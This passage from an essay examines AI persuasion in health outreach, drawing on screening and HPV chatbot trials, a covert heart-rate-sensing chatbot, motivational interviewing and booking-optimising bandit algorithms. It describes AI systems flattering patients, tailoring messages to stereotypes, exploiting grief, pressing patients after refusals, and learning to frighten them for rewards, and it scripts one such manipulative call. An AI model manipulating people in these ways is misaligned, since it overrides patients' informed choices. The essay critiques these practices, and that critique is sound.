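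Good nurses routinely tailor how they speak to a patient's traits and mood, for example by being gentler with a nervous patient, but usually so that the patient can take in the information. A nurse who saw that her gentle manner was making someone agree to things he didn't understand would be expected to stop and explain, whereas software that learns only from bookings would count his agreement as a success.

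### A message for a conservative man of 48

The colorectal screening trial by Sehgal and colleagues shows what a language model did with personal data when researchers asked it to persuade. In May and June 2025, they recruited American adults aged 45 to 75 from an online panel who had never had bowel screening or weren't sure whether they had. The main analysis covered 915 people, each of whom got one of four things at random:

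- a short story about a cat and a dog in a storm, which served as the control
- a leaflet for patients from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA)
- a single message that OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 wrote for that reader
- a conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to use motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change

Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on the material. The story and the leaflet were each 642 words long, and the researchers asked the model for the same length.

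In both AI groups, the researchers gave the model the participant's age, gender, education, political leaning, type of community (rural, suburban or urban), self-rated health and time since last seeing a doctor. For the single message, they also gave it the text of the JAMA leaflet. They asked for a persuasive pamphlet and told the model not to provide false information, but they didn't ask it to help the reader decide.

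The researchers didn't tell people who read the single message that an AI had written it. They told the chatbot group to expect a neutral, non-judgmental AI. This was misleading, even if the chatbot was gentle, because it was instructed to persuade people to get screened.

Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to have each test within a year. At the start, the average ratings were about 32 for a stool test and 31 for a colonoscopy. The table shows how much each kind of material raised these ratings compared with the control story.

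| | Stool test | Colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert leaflet | 7.5 points | 5.3 points |
| Single AI message | 12.9 points | 5.9 points |
| AI chatbot | 13.8 points | 4.6 points |

The AI versions beat the leaflet by five or six points for stool tests but showed no advantage for colonoscopy. Sehgal and colleagues suggest this is because people know less about stool tests and have fewer fixed objections to them. The stool-test advantage is fairly fragile. When the researchers simply compared each person's rating before and after, the single message's lead over the leaflet shrank to 4.2 points, which was borderline statistically significant. The trial found no reliable difference between the chatbot and the single message, but it was too small to show that they work equally well.

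These are intentions, measured straight after reading. In the vaccine trials, messages often raised intentions without detectably raising vaccinations. Sehgal and colleagues cite an English study in which about 80% of people who intended to have another kind of bowel examination did attend. But an intention formed during three minutes of reading for a paid survey may be weaker than most.

### What the model wrote

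The trial's appendix includes a sample message for a 48-year-old suburban man with conservative politics. Its opening addresses men who "take responsibility seriously". One section, headed "Conservative Values: Self-Reliance and Protecting What Matters Most", presents cancer as a threat to faith, family and freedom. The message ends by telling him that his community and loved ones are counting on him.

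None of the data showed whether he had a family. The model also had no data on how he makes decisions, so describing him as a man who weighs every decision carefully was flattery. His politics have no bearing on what a colonoscopy would do for him. He had only marked his politics on a scale, and the model filled in the rest from a stereotype. Self-reliance may be a real value of his and a good reason to look after his health, but he never stated it, so the message was tailored to inferred traits even though it appeared to be tailored to stated values.

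The message was also more confident than its source. The JAMA leaflet rates the net benefit of screening at ages 45 to 49 as moderate, with moderate certainty. The message mentioned bleeding and infection, but added that for most men his age the benefit "overwhelms these uncommon risks". Two clinicians reviewed 100 samples of the AI's output between them and judged every one accurate and clinically appropriate. Their review is reassuring about medical errors, but a fact-check would find little to correct in an emotional appeal, such as a line about loved ones counting on you.

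To see which tactics the model used overall, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate each single message for 49 tactics, from 0 (absent) to 3 (prominent). The average rating was 2.06 for social norms, 1.49 for appeals to identity and 1.41 for facts. The gap between norms and facts is less clear than it looks because the norms category contains only three tactics, including family responsibility, while the facts category includes rarely used ones such as analogies.

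The scores for single tactics are more informative. Personal responsibility averaged 2.74 and screening statistics 1.05. Cost and insurance averaged 0.5, as did where to get screened locally, but the model had been given no information about prices, transport or clinics. It had been given each reader's education, yet it wrote at about a ninth-grade level for nearly everyone, while the American Medical Association recommends sixth grade. The single messages therefore did little to address practical barriers or adjust reading level, the two most clearly helpful kinds of tailoring.

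Participants also rated the importance of 13 reasons for hesitating about screening, before and after the intervention. None of these ratings changed relative to the control in any group. People became more willing to be screened without reporting that their worries mattered less. The messages may have increased motivation without reducing those worries, or the questions may have been too broad to detect a change, since they didn't separate stool tests from colonoscopies. The leaflet didn't change the ratings either, so the result isn't specific to AI. The unchanged ratings are still evidence against the idea that the AI worked by finding and answering each person's concern.

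The trial also can't show that tailoring caused the extra gain. Besides being tailored, the single message differed from the leaflet in authorship, persuasive purpose and style. Isolating the effect of tailoring would require another group that read a persuasive GPT-4.1 message written without personal data. Nineteen readers said personalisation or relevance convinced them, but this is weak evidence because most people in the Copenhagen pamphlet study couldn't identify what had influenced them.

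### Does tailoring make AI more persuasive?

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven studies with 1,788 people and found that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when tailored to a reader's personality, politics or moral outlook. But in some of the studies, people chose between two messages tailored in opposite directions, such as an iPhone advertisement for extraverts and one for introverts, so an extravert may have preferred the first only because they disliked the second.

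Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, ran online debates with 820 participants. People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal information had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. If, for example, 30 in 100 people would move towards a human opponent's view, about 44 in 100 would move towards GPT-4's. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and could have been due to chance.

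This result compares GPT-4 with humans. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a nearly identical figure from the same research as if the comparison were with an untailored persuader, and calls the importance of personalisation a consensus. GPT-4 had a clear advantage over humans in one condition and an unclear one in the other, but this doesn't show that the two versions of GPT-4 differed from each other.

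There is no consensus that tailoring helps, because several other studies found little or no benefit. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports that Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found none when they tested political messages in 2024. In a much larger set of experiments, described in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models talked to 76,977 British adults about political issues. Tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to persuade, although the methods that raised persuasion most also tended to make the models less accurate.

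In some of these conversations, the model started with the person's own explanation of their view. This may have given it little advantage, because people could also explain their views to the untailored model as they talked.

Research in other settings is just as mixed. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI arguments shifted political attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and personalised messages did no better than a single generic one. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* reports that personalised AI advertisements didn't significantly increase engagement in a test on Meta's advertising platforms. But *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes a study in which political advertisements that matched the reader's personality were slightly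 more persuasive.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. That comparison does not show whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive, and only one of the seven studies used personalisation. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) pooled 53 experiments on tailoring and found that personalised advertisements were generally more effective than generic ones. Advertising differs considerably from screening, however, because a purchase is easier to undo.

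Caffier and colleagues compared tailored messages with generic ones, which the colorectal trial did not do. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans read short appeals from six cancer research charities and could give away a ten-cent bonus. Humans wrote half the appeals and GPT-4.5 the other half. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to roughly the opposite kind of person. In the first experiment, appeals tailored to the reader raised no more than generic ones. In the second, they raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic ones, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

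In both experiments, people rated GPT-4.5's appeals as less persuasive when they were mismatched to the reader than when they were generic. A health system that guesses its patients' politics or personality will guess wrong for many of them, and may do worse than if it had sent everyone the same well-written letter.

Tailoring to traits probably adds a little to a good general message, though very little of this evidence concerns patients. It is therefore hard to justify in outreach and would probably fail the necessity test, because a plain message may work nearly as well. But a small average effect can include larger effects on a few people. If alarming messages work very well on a small number of anxious patients, the software would learn to target them even though the average gain could be tiny.

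A campaign can do harm even if it doesn't use personality profiles, because a model can pressure everyone with the same appeals without knowing anything about them. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Generated Ads* that AI advertisements tailored to personality did about as well as human ones. When the advertisements used broad appeals such as authority and consensus, people preferred the AI versions 59% of the time.

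*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, argues that asking which kind of tailoring helps, and by how much, is more useful than asking whether tailoring works at all. Most of these experiments tailored messages to demographics, politics or personality, probably because those are easy to collect. Tailoring to practical barriers, which is the kind of tailoring most likely to help a patient, has been studied much less.

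Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026), in *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, came closer. They asked 31 older adults about a health habit they wanted to change and what stood in the way, then had a language model write each of them stories about someone with a similar difficulty. Participants found these more relevant and relatable than fixed stories, which isn't surprising, because the fixed stories were always about diet, whatever the reader's goal was. The researchers also presented the AI's stories as posts by real older people. In a campaign, that would be a serious deception, because a story about a neighbour who kept walking through a bad winter gives the reader good reason to take heart only if the neighbour exists.

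### A chatbot with access to heart rate

Besides traits that change slowly, such as age and politics, software can respond to how a person is feeling during the conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that did this secretly. Twenty-four people aged 18 to 40 each had four spoken conversations while wearing a virtual reality headset. The GPT-4 Turbo chatbot argued against opinions they had already expressed about matters such as education or the cost of living. In half of the conversations, it received data on their heart rate and pupil size after each turn, with instructions to work out their state, adjust its tone and not mention the signals.

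Before the researchers revealed the sensing halfway through the session, participants rated the sensing chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one. Over the whole session, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). These counts include conversations after the reveal, so they don't measure the effect of secret sensing alone.

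Once participants knew about the sensing, the sensing chatbot's advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but the study found no clear sign that the chatbot moved their opinions less. One participant said that even after being told about the signals, they "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". The researchers always revealed the sensing at the midpoint, so tiredness or practice could also explain the lower ratings.

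The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot read people's emotions and found the right moment to push. The researchers switched the data and the instructions to adapt on and off together, so the instructions may explain some of the effect. With sensing on, the chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions, which might be persuasive whether or not it interpreted people's pulse correctly. The study was small, its participants were recruited through a university, and none of them were making decisions about their health.

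Even so, it is a warning for outreach, because a phone call carries similar clues, such as a shaky voice or a long pause, and software can analyse them without a headset. An outreach agent that detects distress could slow down, stop asking for a booking or offer a nurse. But it could also learn that people in distress agree more easily, and press them harder. A health system can allow the helpful uses and rule out the harmful one by requiring that signs of distress may reduce the pressure on a patient but never increase it.

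### The widow's record

Marta, an invented patient, is 63 and overdue for bowel screening. Her husband died of bowel cancer two years ago. This is in her record because she told her doctor about it when she couldn't sleep after the funeral. A health system could use the fact in at least three ways:

- "Bowel cancer has already taken someone from your family. Don't let your children lose you too. Book today."
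- "You're due to decide about bowel screening. We know your husband died of bowel cancer, and we're sorry. His illness doesn't mean you inherited a higher risk. Would you like to talk to a nurse?"
- "You're due to decide about bowel screening. Here are the benefits and risks. Reply YES, NO or LATER, or NURSE to talk it over." The software has used her record to leave out stories about cancer deaths and to stop automated phone calls.

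The text about her children may contain no false sentence, but it is misleading. Inherited risk comes through blood relatives, usually parents, siblings and children, as listed in the sample conversation in Sehgal and colleagues' appendix. Marta could easily take "your family" to mean that she is in special danger. She and her husband may have shared habits that raise the risk, such as smoking, but the sender doesn't know whether they did.

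Reminding Marta of her husband's death to get her screened exploits her grief. A defender might reply that people put off screening because cancer seems remote, and that her memories could correct this. But she already knows how bad the disease is, and his death isn't evidence of how likely she is to get it or how much a test would help, so the reminder would only make the message hurt more.

The text that openly mentions her husband is harder to judge. It is accurate, hides nothing and may relieve a fear she has carried for two years. But it also repeats something she told her doctor in confidence, and she reads it on a bus. The same words could be kind from a nurse who knows her, but an automated sender has no way to detect whether today is a bad day for her to read them. It should let her raise the subject and answer accurately if she does.

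The plain text is the best of the three, even though it is the only one that uses her record without her being able to see it. The hidden step removes pressure, though it might look suspicious on the hidden-influence account of manipulation. Most people in her position probably wouldn't feel tricked to learn that someone had left out the death stories, but some would object to any use of the record. A health system can avoid much of the problem by leaving stories about deaths out of everyone's messages, so that the software needs less information about her.

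Suppose, however, that a learning system finds that bereaved patients book more often around the anniversary of the death, and sends Marta the plain text that week. A reviewer who read the text would find nothing wrong with it, but its timing would exploit her grief almost as surely as the text about her children does. To prevent this, the health system has to keep bereavement out of the data the software uses to choose wording and timing, and allow it only in fixed rules that make outreach gentler.

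## Conversations that answer objections, and the patient's refusal

A text message can only invite Marta to reply, but an outreach agent on the phone can ask what is holding her back and tailor its response to her answer. If she can't take a day off for a colonoscopy, it can tell her about the stool test, which she can do at home.

The same ability makes a conversation hard to leave. People often turn down an invitation with a polite excuse, so a patient who doesn't want a test may say she is busy. An agent that treats this as a practical barrier will offer an evening appointment, and then a lift. She then has to invent another excuse or explain herself. The agent can return to an earlier objection, has an answer for each new one and never gets tired. Eventually she runs out of things to say, but that doesn't mean she has changed her mind. After six friendly minutes, refusing may also feel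 rude, much as it does for the patient whose doctor will be upset if she turns down a drug.

### Motivational interviewing with a fixed goal

Some developers try to avoid arguments with patients by having the software use motivational interviewing, as the chatbot in the colorectal screening trial did. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed this counselling style, which spread first through addiction treatment. According to *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* (Black and Helgason, 2018), the counsellor builds a working relationship, settles on a focus, draws out the person's own reasons for changing, and helps make a plan once the person is ready. The counsellor mainly uses open questions, affirmation, summaries, and "reflections", which restate what the person has said.

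The counsellor pays particular attention to statements in favour of change, which Miller and Rollnick call "change talk", and tries to get more of them. If Tom says that he dreads the preparation but that his brother's illness shook him, the counsellor asks more about the brother.

Miller and Rollnick (2009) argue in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* that motivational interviewing isn't a trick for getting people to agree, because it can't create a motivation that the person lacks. They also say the change must be in the person's own interest, and that it would be unethical to use the method to sell a product or "fill private treatment beds". When a diamond company advertised for a motivational interviewer, they replied in *Non-Ethical Practice of MI* that nobody should use the method to get people to do something that benefits the provider.

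A strict reading of this would exclude nearly every clinic, since clinics earn money from patients who come in. A more workable reading is that the provider should be willing to have the same conversation even if it earned nothing from the outcome. A contractor paid per booking would probably fail that test.

A fixed goal doesn't by itself make the method wrong, since a counsellor helping someone drink less has a goal too. But it does raise the question of whether the reasons patients voice are really their own. Black and Helgason discuss this for dying patients who are unsure whether to tell their families. The defence is that the method works only when the change fits what the person already values. The objection is that encouraging a patient to make almost any set of statements might shift their behaviour, even when the statements don't reflect their values, while good reasons on the other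 side go unexplored. The method often fails, which is consistent with the defence, but Black and Helgason point out that this doesn't show that nobody was manipulated.

They prefer a neutral version, in which the counsellor explores both sides equally. They would still allow the goal-directed version if the counsellor is open about the aim and the patient agrees, partly because neutrality is harder to learn. In outreach, the neutral version suits the PSA test and the goal-directed version suits the measles vaccine. The difficulty of learning neutrality is a weaker reason for software, which doesn't need years of practice, although someone would have to check that it stays neutral.

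The fixed goal does the most damage when the agent can't abandon it. Miller and Rollnick describe a trial in which a manual required therapists to end a single session with a plan for giving up drugs, whether or not the client was ready. About two thirds of the clients became more committed during the session, and as a group they stayed almost completely off drugs for a year. The others also became more committed at first, but their commitment fell back to zero when the planning began. Miller and Rollnick think a skilled counsellor would have stopped at that point. An outreach agent that must ask for a booking before it hangs up likewise has to ask whether or not the patient is ready.

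There is little evidence on how well software uses the method. *New Doc on the Block*, a 2025 review, found 15 studies, of which three were randomised trials and most were early tests. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Chatbot to Enhance HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis* describes a recent example, a chatbot meant to increase the use of medicine that prevents HIV infection. Its designers chose that outcome before any patient used it. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) reports that training AI counsellors to be more attuned to resistant clients can make them less persistent in pursuing the session's goal. A patient who has said no might welcome that change, even though it is a defect for a health system that wants bookings.

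The method also does not reliably increase uptake when people use it. *A Cluster Randomized Trial of a Vaccination Communication Educational Intervention* randomly assigned ten American veterans' health facilities to train their staff in it or continue as usual. The training made no significant difference to Covid vaccination among 338,718 veterans.

### Three trials of HPV chatbots

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancers and some other cancers. Vaccination works best before people become sexually active, so parents usually decide. Three trials tested whether a chatbot could influence that decision, and their results seem to conflict.

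Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, tested chatbots on parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. The University of Pennsylvania team overlapped with the one behind the colorectal trial. ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports the published results for 1,297 parents whose children were unvaccinated against HPV or might have been. The researchers randomly assigned each parent to no message, official health text from their own country, or one of two GPT-4o chatbots. One chatbot used the model's normal style, and the other was chattier and limited to three sentences per message. Both were given the parent's main reason for not vaccinating. Parents spent at least three minutes on the text or the chat.

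At the start, parents rated their chance of vaccinating within a year at 27.4 out of 100 on average. The official text raised this by 13.5 points compared with no message. The default chatbot did about as well, and the chattier one did 5 points worse than the text. After 45 days, only the text still had a detectable effect, of 5.9 points. None of the three changed how many parents reported that their child had been vaccinated, though 45 days is short compared with the year parents were asked about.

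The chatbots also wrote much more than the parents, who typed 63 words on average. The default chatbot averaged 821 words and the more conversational one 373. Miller and Rollnick note that the client usually talks much more than the counsellor in client-centred counselling, from which their method, motivational interviewing, grew. Yet when the researchers had another AI model grade the conversations for an earlier version of the paper, it rated the chatbots' use of motivational interviewing highly. Typing takes more effort than talking, but a health system still shouldn't accept such a grade as proof that an agent listens.

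The Chinese trial looks much more encouraging. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a GPT-4 chatbot in a trial of 2,671 parents of girls in 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province. Half the classes were assigned to the chatbot, which drew its answers from a database checked by public health experts. Within two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of those who got only the usual local promotion.

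Most of these parents had only booked an appointment. In the chatbot group, 17 girls were vaccinated and 75 had appointments, compared with 1 and 24 in the other group. The researchers checked vaccinations against official records, but parents reported the appointments themselves. Families had to pay for the vaccine, and the version most parents preferred was scarce, so some of the appointments may have been months away.

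In October 2025, the third trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, recruited 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. It compared a GPT-4 Turbo chat about the vaccine with a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and with an AI chat about something else.

| Trial | Chatbot compared with | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
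| Chinese schools | Usual local promotion | 7.1% vaccinated or booked, against 1.8% |
| Pennsylvania team | No message | Higher intentions at first, no change in uptake |
| Pennsylvania team | Official text | One version no better, the other worse |
| October 2025 | Chat about another topic | Intentions 9.7 points higher for sons, 7.7 for daughters |
| October 2025 | CDC brochure | No reliable difference |

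Much of the disagreement disappears once the results are sorted by comparison group. Chatbots do better than little or no intervention, and roughly as well as a good page of text. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," says Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author of the Pennsylvania trial, in Scheffler's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*. Comparisons with text can also be unequal. In an earlier American study, a chatbot beat a CDC brochure by about 4 points, but parents had to spend only one minute on the brochure and spent an average of twelve with the chatbot.

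The comparison group can't fully explain the difference, because the Pennsylvania chatbots didn't increase uptake even compared with no message. The parents may explain more. About three quarters of the Chinese parents were already willing to vaccinate, and the chatbot didn't detectably change that. It improved their knowledge slightly, from 6.3 to 7.1 correct answers out of 10, and it could tell them where to go. Study coordinators also re-sent the link every four days, which Hou and colleagues admit may have increased interest by itself. So the Chinese chatbot seems mostly to have helped people who, like Ellen, wanted the care but hadn't arranged it, while the Pennsylvania chatbots were used to persuade people more like Tom.

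*A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* reports a trial of two chatbots with 374 people in Hong Kong aged 65 or over. More people got a free vaccination if their chatbot tailored its material and answered questions than if it delivered standard material. The trial changed both features at once, so it can't show whether answering questions made the difference.

### Should an agent avoid talking about safety?

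A careless manager could easily misuse one finding in the preprint of the Pennsylvania trial, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025). Parents had lower intentions to vaccinate after conversations with more evidence and more talk of safety, and higher intentions after conversations that mentioned trusted experts or the protection of the wider community.

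Parents helped to choose what they discussed with the chatbot, so the link between talk of side effects and lower intentions doesn't show that chatbots should steer parents away from the subject. A father who is worried about side effects might ask about them and end the conversation less willing than a mother who only wanted to know the right age. His worry could have produced both the safety talk and the low intention. The analysis accounted for intentions before the chat, but one starting score can't capture everything that shapes a conversation. Sehgal and colleagues warn against reading the pattern as cause and effect.

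The trial's official text also weakly suggests the opposite, since it contained a lot of evidence and raised intentions at least as much as either chatbot. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign some chatbots to discuss safety more fully. Even if that lowered intentions, parents would still be entitled to answers about safety. In China, 89% of the parents who used the chatbot asked about safety or side effects.

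### Spanish-speaking patients and the agent called Ana

In September 2024, WellSpan Health, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, had an AI agent called Ana phone 1,878 patients who were due for bowel screening and had no active online account. Ana spoke English or Spanish, explained the stool test, answered questions and offered to send a kit. *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities in Colorectal Cancer Screening* (Bhimani, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports that 18.2% of the Spanish speakers asked for a kit, compared with 7.1% of the English speakers.

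Part of the gap arose because the agent reached a larger share of the Spanish speakers (69.6%) than of the English speakers (53.0%). Among patients it reached, roughly 26% of Spanish speakers and 13% of English speakers asked for a kit, so Spanish speakers were still about twice as likely to agree. Their calls were also longer, averaging 6 minutes compared with 4. Bhimani and colleagues adjusted for call length, but that correction is doubtful because agreeing to a kit and giving delivery details may itself lengthen a call.

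The study had no randomised control group, so it can't show how many patients would have asked a Spanish-speaking clerk for a kit or ticked a box on a Spanish letter. Nine of its twelve authors worked for Hippocratic AI, the company that makes Ana and paid for the study. None of this makes the figures wrong, but they measure only agreement on the phone, and the study has no data on completed tests.

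The hopeful explanation is that the agent removed a barrier. Some of these patients may never have had anyone explain the test to them in Spanish, and many would have wanted it all along. The worrying explanation is that some patients agreed out of deference, because the caller spoke for the hospital, because refusing seemed impolite, or because they weren't sure they were allowed to refuse. Assuming this only of Spanish speakers would be a stereotype. Some English speakers may also have agreed out of deference, and both explanations could be true of different patients within each group.

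Returned kits would only partly help to tell these apart. A patient might keep a kit because she never wanted it or because the instructions confused her, and a deferential patient might return one she didn't want. WellSpan would also need to ask patients soon after the call whether they knew the test was optional, whether they knew what a positive result leads to, and whether they were glad they had agreed. The recordings could show how many patients had refused before agreeing.

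It would be even better to run an experiment in which the agent tells a random half of the patients, "You're free to say no, and it won't affect your other care." If this sentence made little difference, deference would be a less likely explanation. If it sharply reduced requests among Spanish speakers but not English speakers, some of the apparent success was probably deference.

### "Not now", "no" and "stop calling"

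Software that scores calls by bookings may record every refusal as the same failure. Patients mean different things by them.

| The patient says | She is declining | The agent should |
|---|---|---|
| "Not now" | A decision today | Ask whether and when to try again, and keep to that |
| "No" | The care | Accept it, say how to change her mind, and end outreach about that care |
| "Stop calling" | The contact | End the call and make sure nobody else calls for the same purpose |

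"Not now" is the only one of these after which the agent may try again, and the patient should set the date. A mother who says it because she is collecting her children from school hasn't said what she thinks about mammograms. If she says "not now" a third time, though, she may be trying to say no politely, and the agent could make that easier by asking whether she would rather not hear about it again.

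A patient may refuse because of a mistaken belief. Suppose he turns down a free stool test because he thinks it costs $500. If the agent ended the conversation there, it would leave him misinformed, which isn't very respectful. It should correct the mistake once and then let him decide. But patients don't have to explain a refusal, so if he gives no reason, the agent shouldn't ask for one.

A simple way to check whether an agent is correcting mistakes or just overcoming resistance is to see whether it also corrects mistakes that lead patients to say yes. For example, some patients agree to screening because they think a clear test means they can't get bowel cancer. If an agent corrects a patient who declines because he wrongly expects a bill, but books one who wrongly expects complete protection without correcting her, it is correcting mistakes only when they would prevent a booking.

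A request to stop calling requires the least conversation. The agent shouldn't ask why, offer to text instead, or mention the test again. The request has to reach every contractor that works for the health system, or the patient will have to repeat it when another one calls. The law on automated calls adds other requirements. Asking for the calls to stop doesn't mean that the patient has refused care, so her doctor can still raise screening at a visit, and someone must still tell her about an abnormal result.

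### One call with two endings

Suppose an agent phones Tom, says it is an automated assistant from his clinic, and asks whether he'd like to talk about bowel screening. Tom says he has read the leaflet and doesn't want a colonoscopy, because a man he used to work with ended up in hospital after one.

In an acceptable continuation, the agent says, "Serious injuries are uncommon, but they do happen, and this is your decision. There's also a stool test you can do at home, though a positive result usually leads to a colonoscopy. Would you like to hear about it, or shall I leave it there?" Tom tells it to leave it there. The agent says the clinic won't call about this again and he can ring if he changes his mind, then hangs up.

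In an unacceptable conversation, the agent says, "I'm so sorry about your friend, Tom. I can hear how much you want to stay well for your family. Let me hold Tuesday at 10 for you, just to keep your options open." Tom says he'd rather not. The agent replies, "It's completely normal to be nervous. Most people who felt like you were so glad they went. Shall I make it Thursday?"

The second agent responds as if Tom had mentioned a family and said he was nervous, but he did neither. It turns his reason into a feeling, which it can soothe without discussing the risk of injury. It also treats his refusal as a scheduling problem. A quick reviewer might still rate it highly for motivational interviewing, because it sounds kinder, reflects, affirms and never argues. The first agent mentions another test after Tom refuses, which is about as far as it should go. It does so because he objected to the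 colonoscopy, and it also tells him the drawback and offers him a way out.

### Persistence, sympathy and guilt

Until recently, clinics couldn't call a patient endlessly because nurses had other patients to call. An AI agent can keep calling with little staff time, and repeated calls can get a patient to agree without persuading her. Suppose a patient who is reluctant to have a test has a 5% chance on each call of being so tired or distracted that agreeing is easier than refusing. If the calls are independent, the chance that she agrees at least once in ten calls is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even though her opinion of the test hasn't changed.

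A patient who says no in March may change her mind by October. That is a good reason to ask her, when she declines, whether the clinic should check again next year, but it doesn't justify assuming she would say yes. A patient who hasn't replied can still get a few reminders.

Sympathy also needs limits. "That sounds like a hard year" may help a patient say what she needs, but "I'd be so disappointed if you missed this" makes her responsible for the agent's feelings, when there is no good reason to think it will be disappointed. The agent should stay equally warm whatever she decides. If it turns curt when she refuses, she will learn that she has to agree to keep it friendly.

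A human-sounding role can add to this pressure. The Chinese chatbot let parents choose between an "expert" and a warmer "nurse", and 9.6% of those who used the nurse vaccinated or booked, compared with 5.2% of those who used only the expert. Hou and colleagues conclude that the nurse was more effective, but parents picked the role themselves, so those keener to vaccinate may just have preferred it. The nurse was also a chatbot, so a parent who thinks a real nurse is advising her has a false reason to trust the advice.

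Guilt may get a patient to book an appointment, but it is a poor basis for care that takes effort over time. *I Move*, which describes an exercise programme, sets out a theory of motivation that distinguishes acting for something one values from acting to avoid feelings such as guilt. The theory predicts that people are more committed and persist longer when they act for something they value. This difference matters much more for a daily tablet than for a single injection.

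Some guilt is appropriate. A parent who learns that an unvaccinated child can infect a baby may feel guilty about refusing the measles vaccine, and that risk is a real reason to reconsider. In cancer screening, there is usually no such fact to support an agent's appeal to "think of your children."

### Handing over to a person

An agent should offer to connect a patient with a person when the patient asks for one, becomes distressed or confused, or has a question outside the agent's approved answers, or when the call is no longer about screening. If Tom mentions blood in his stool, he needs a clinician to find the cause, and offering him a home kit could delay that.

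Handing patients over to a nurse can also become a way to keep pressing them. If the software hands over everyone who says no, and the nurse has instructions to try again, patients have to refuse twice, and the second refusal is harder because it is to a person. The agent should first ask patients whether they want to talk to a nurse, and accept a no to that as well. If they do, the nurse should see what they have already said and declined, so that they don't have to start again.

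Health systems also need staff to answer patients' questions. In the Chinese trial, 49.1% of parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine within two weeks, compared with 17.6% of the other parents. This may be the trial's best result for informed choice, since these parents could raise their doubts with someone able to check their daughter's record. It also means a campaign that calls 10,000 people could send thousands of them to a clinic, so a health system that can't staff those conversations should make fewer calls.

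## Systems rewarded for uptake

A manager who wants more people screened gives her software a set of messages and tells it to increase bookings. She is unlikely to tell it to frighten patients, but if a frightening message brings in more bookings, the software sends it more often, even if nobody wanted that or notices.

Suppose the software gets one point for each booking and nothing for any other outcome. It then gets no points when a man reads the figures and declines a PSA test, just as it gets none when a man's phone is switched off.

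### How a bandit chooses a message

Bandit algorithms take their name from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them has to divide her coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines she has hardly tried. A contextual bandit has the same problem with messages, and also uses facts about the person it will contact. Song, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, give the mathematics behind the study of exercise messages in the first section. Applied to outreach, the method works like this:

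1. The software reads the patient's features, such as her age, how long she has been overdue and how she answered earlier messages.
2. For each message it could send, it estimates the chance of a booking and how uncertain that estimate is.
3. It picks one message and sends it.
4. It records the reward, which is 1 if she books and 0 if she doesn't.
5. It updates its estimates and moves on to the next patient.

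Always picking the highest estimate would be a mistake, because a good message might do badly with its first few patients by chance and never get another trial. Thompson sampling, the method Song and colleagues used, avoids this by adding some luck to the choice:

message sent = argmaxₐ r̃(x, a)

Here x is the patient's features, a is a message, and r̃(x, a) is a guess at the reward for sending that message to that patient. The software draws each guess at random from the values that are plausible given the results so far, and "argmax" picks the message with the highest guess. A message with few results has a wide range of plausible values, so its guess is sometimes high enough that the software tries it again. As results accumulate, the ranges narrow and the software nearly always picks the message with the highest average reward.

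Song and colleagues calculate each guess by adding a number for the person's outlook that day to a number for the technique. In their published formula, the person's number is the same for all four techniques, so it can't affect which technique ranks highest. To match techniques to people, the formula would need another number for each pairing, such as alarm with an anxious patient. The same addition would let software learn that evening appointments suit people who work days, so the mathematics doesn't separate considerate tailoring from exploitative tailoring.

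### Two messages and two rankings

Suppose a screening programme has one message that includes the harms and another that hides them, and that 31.8% of people agree to the first and 66.7% to the second. Those rates come from the Copenhagen pamphlet study by Jauernik and colleagues, which used an imaginary disease.

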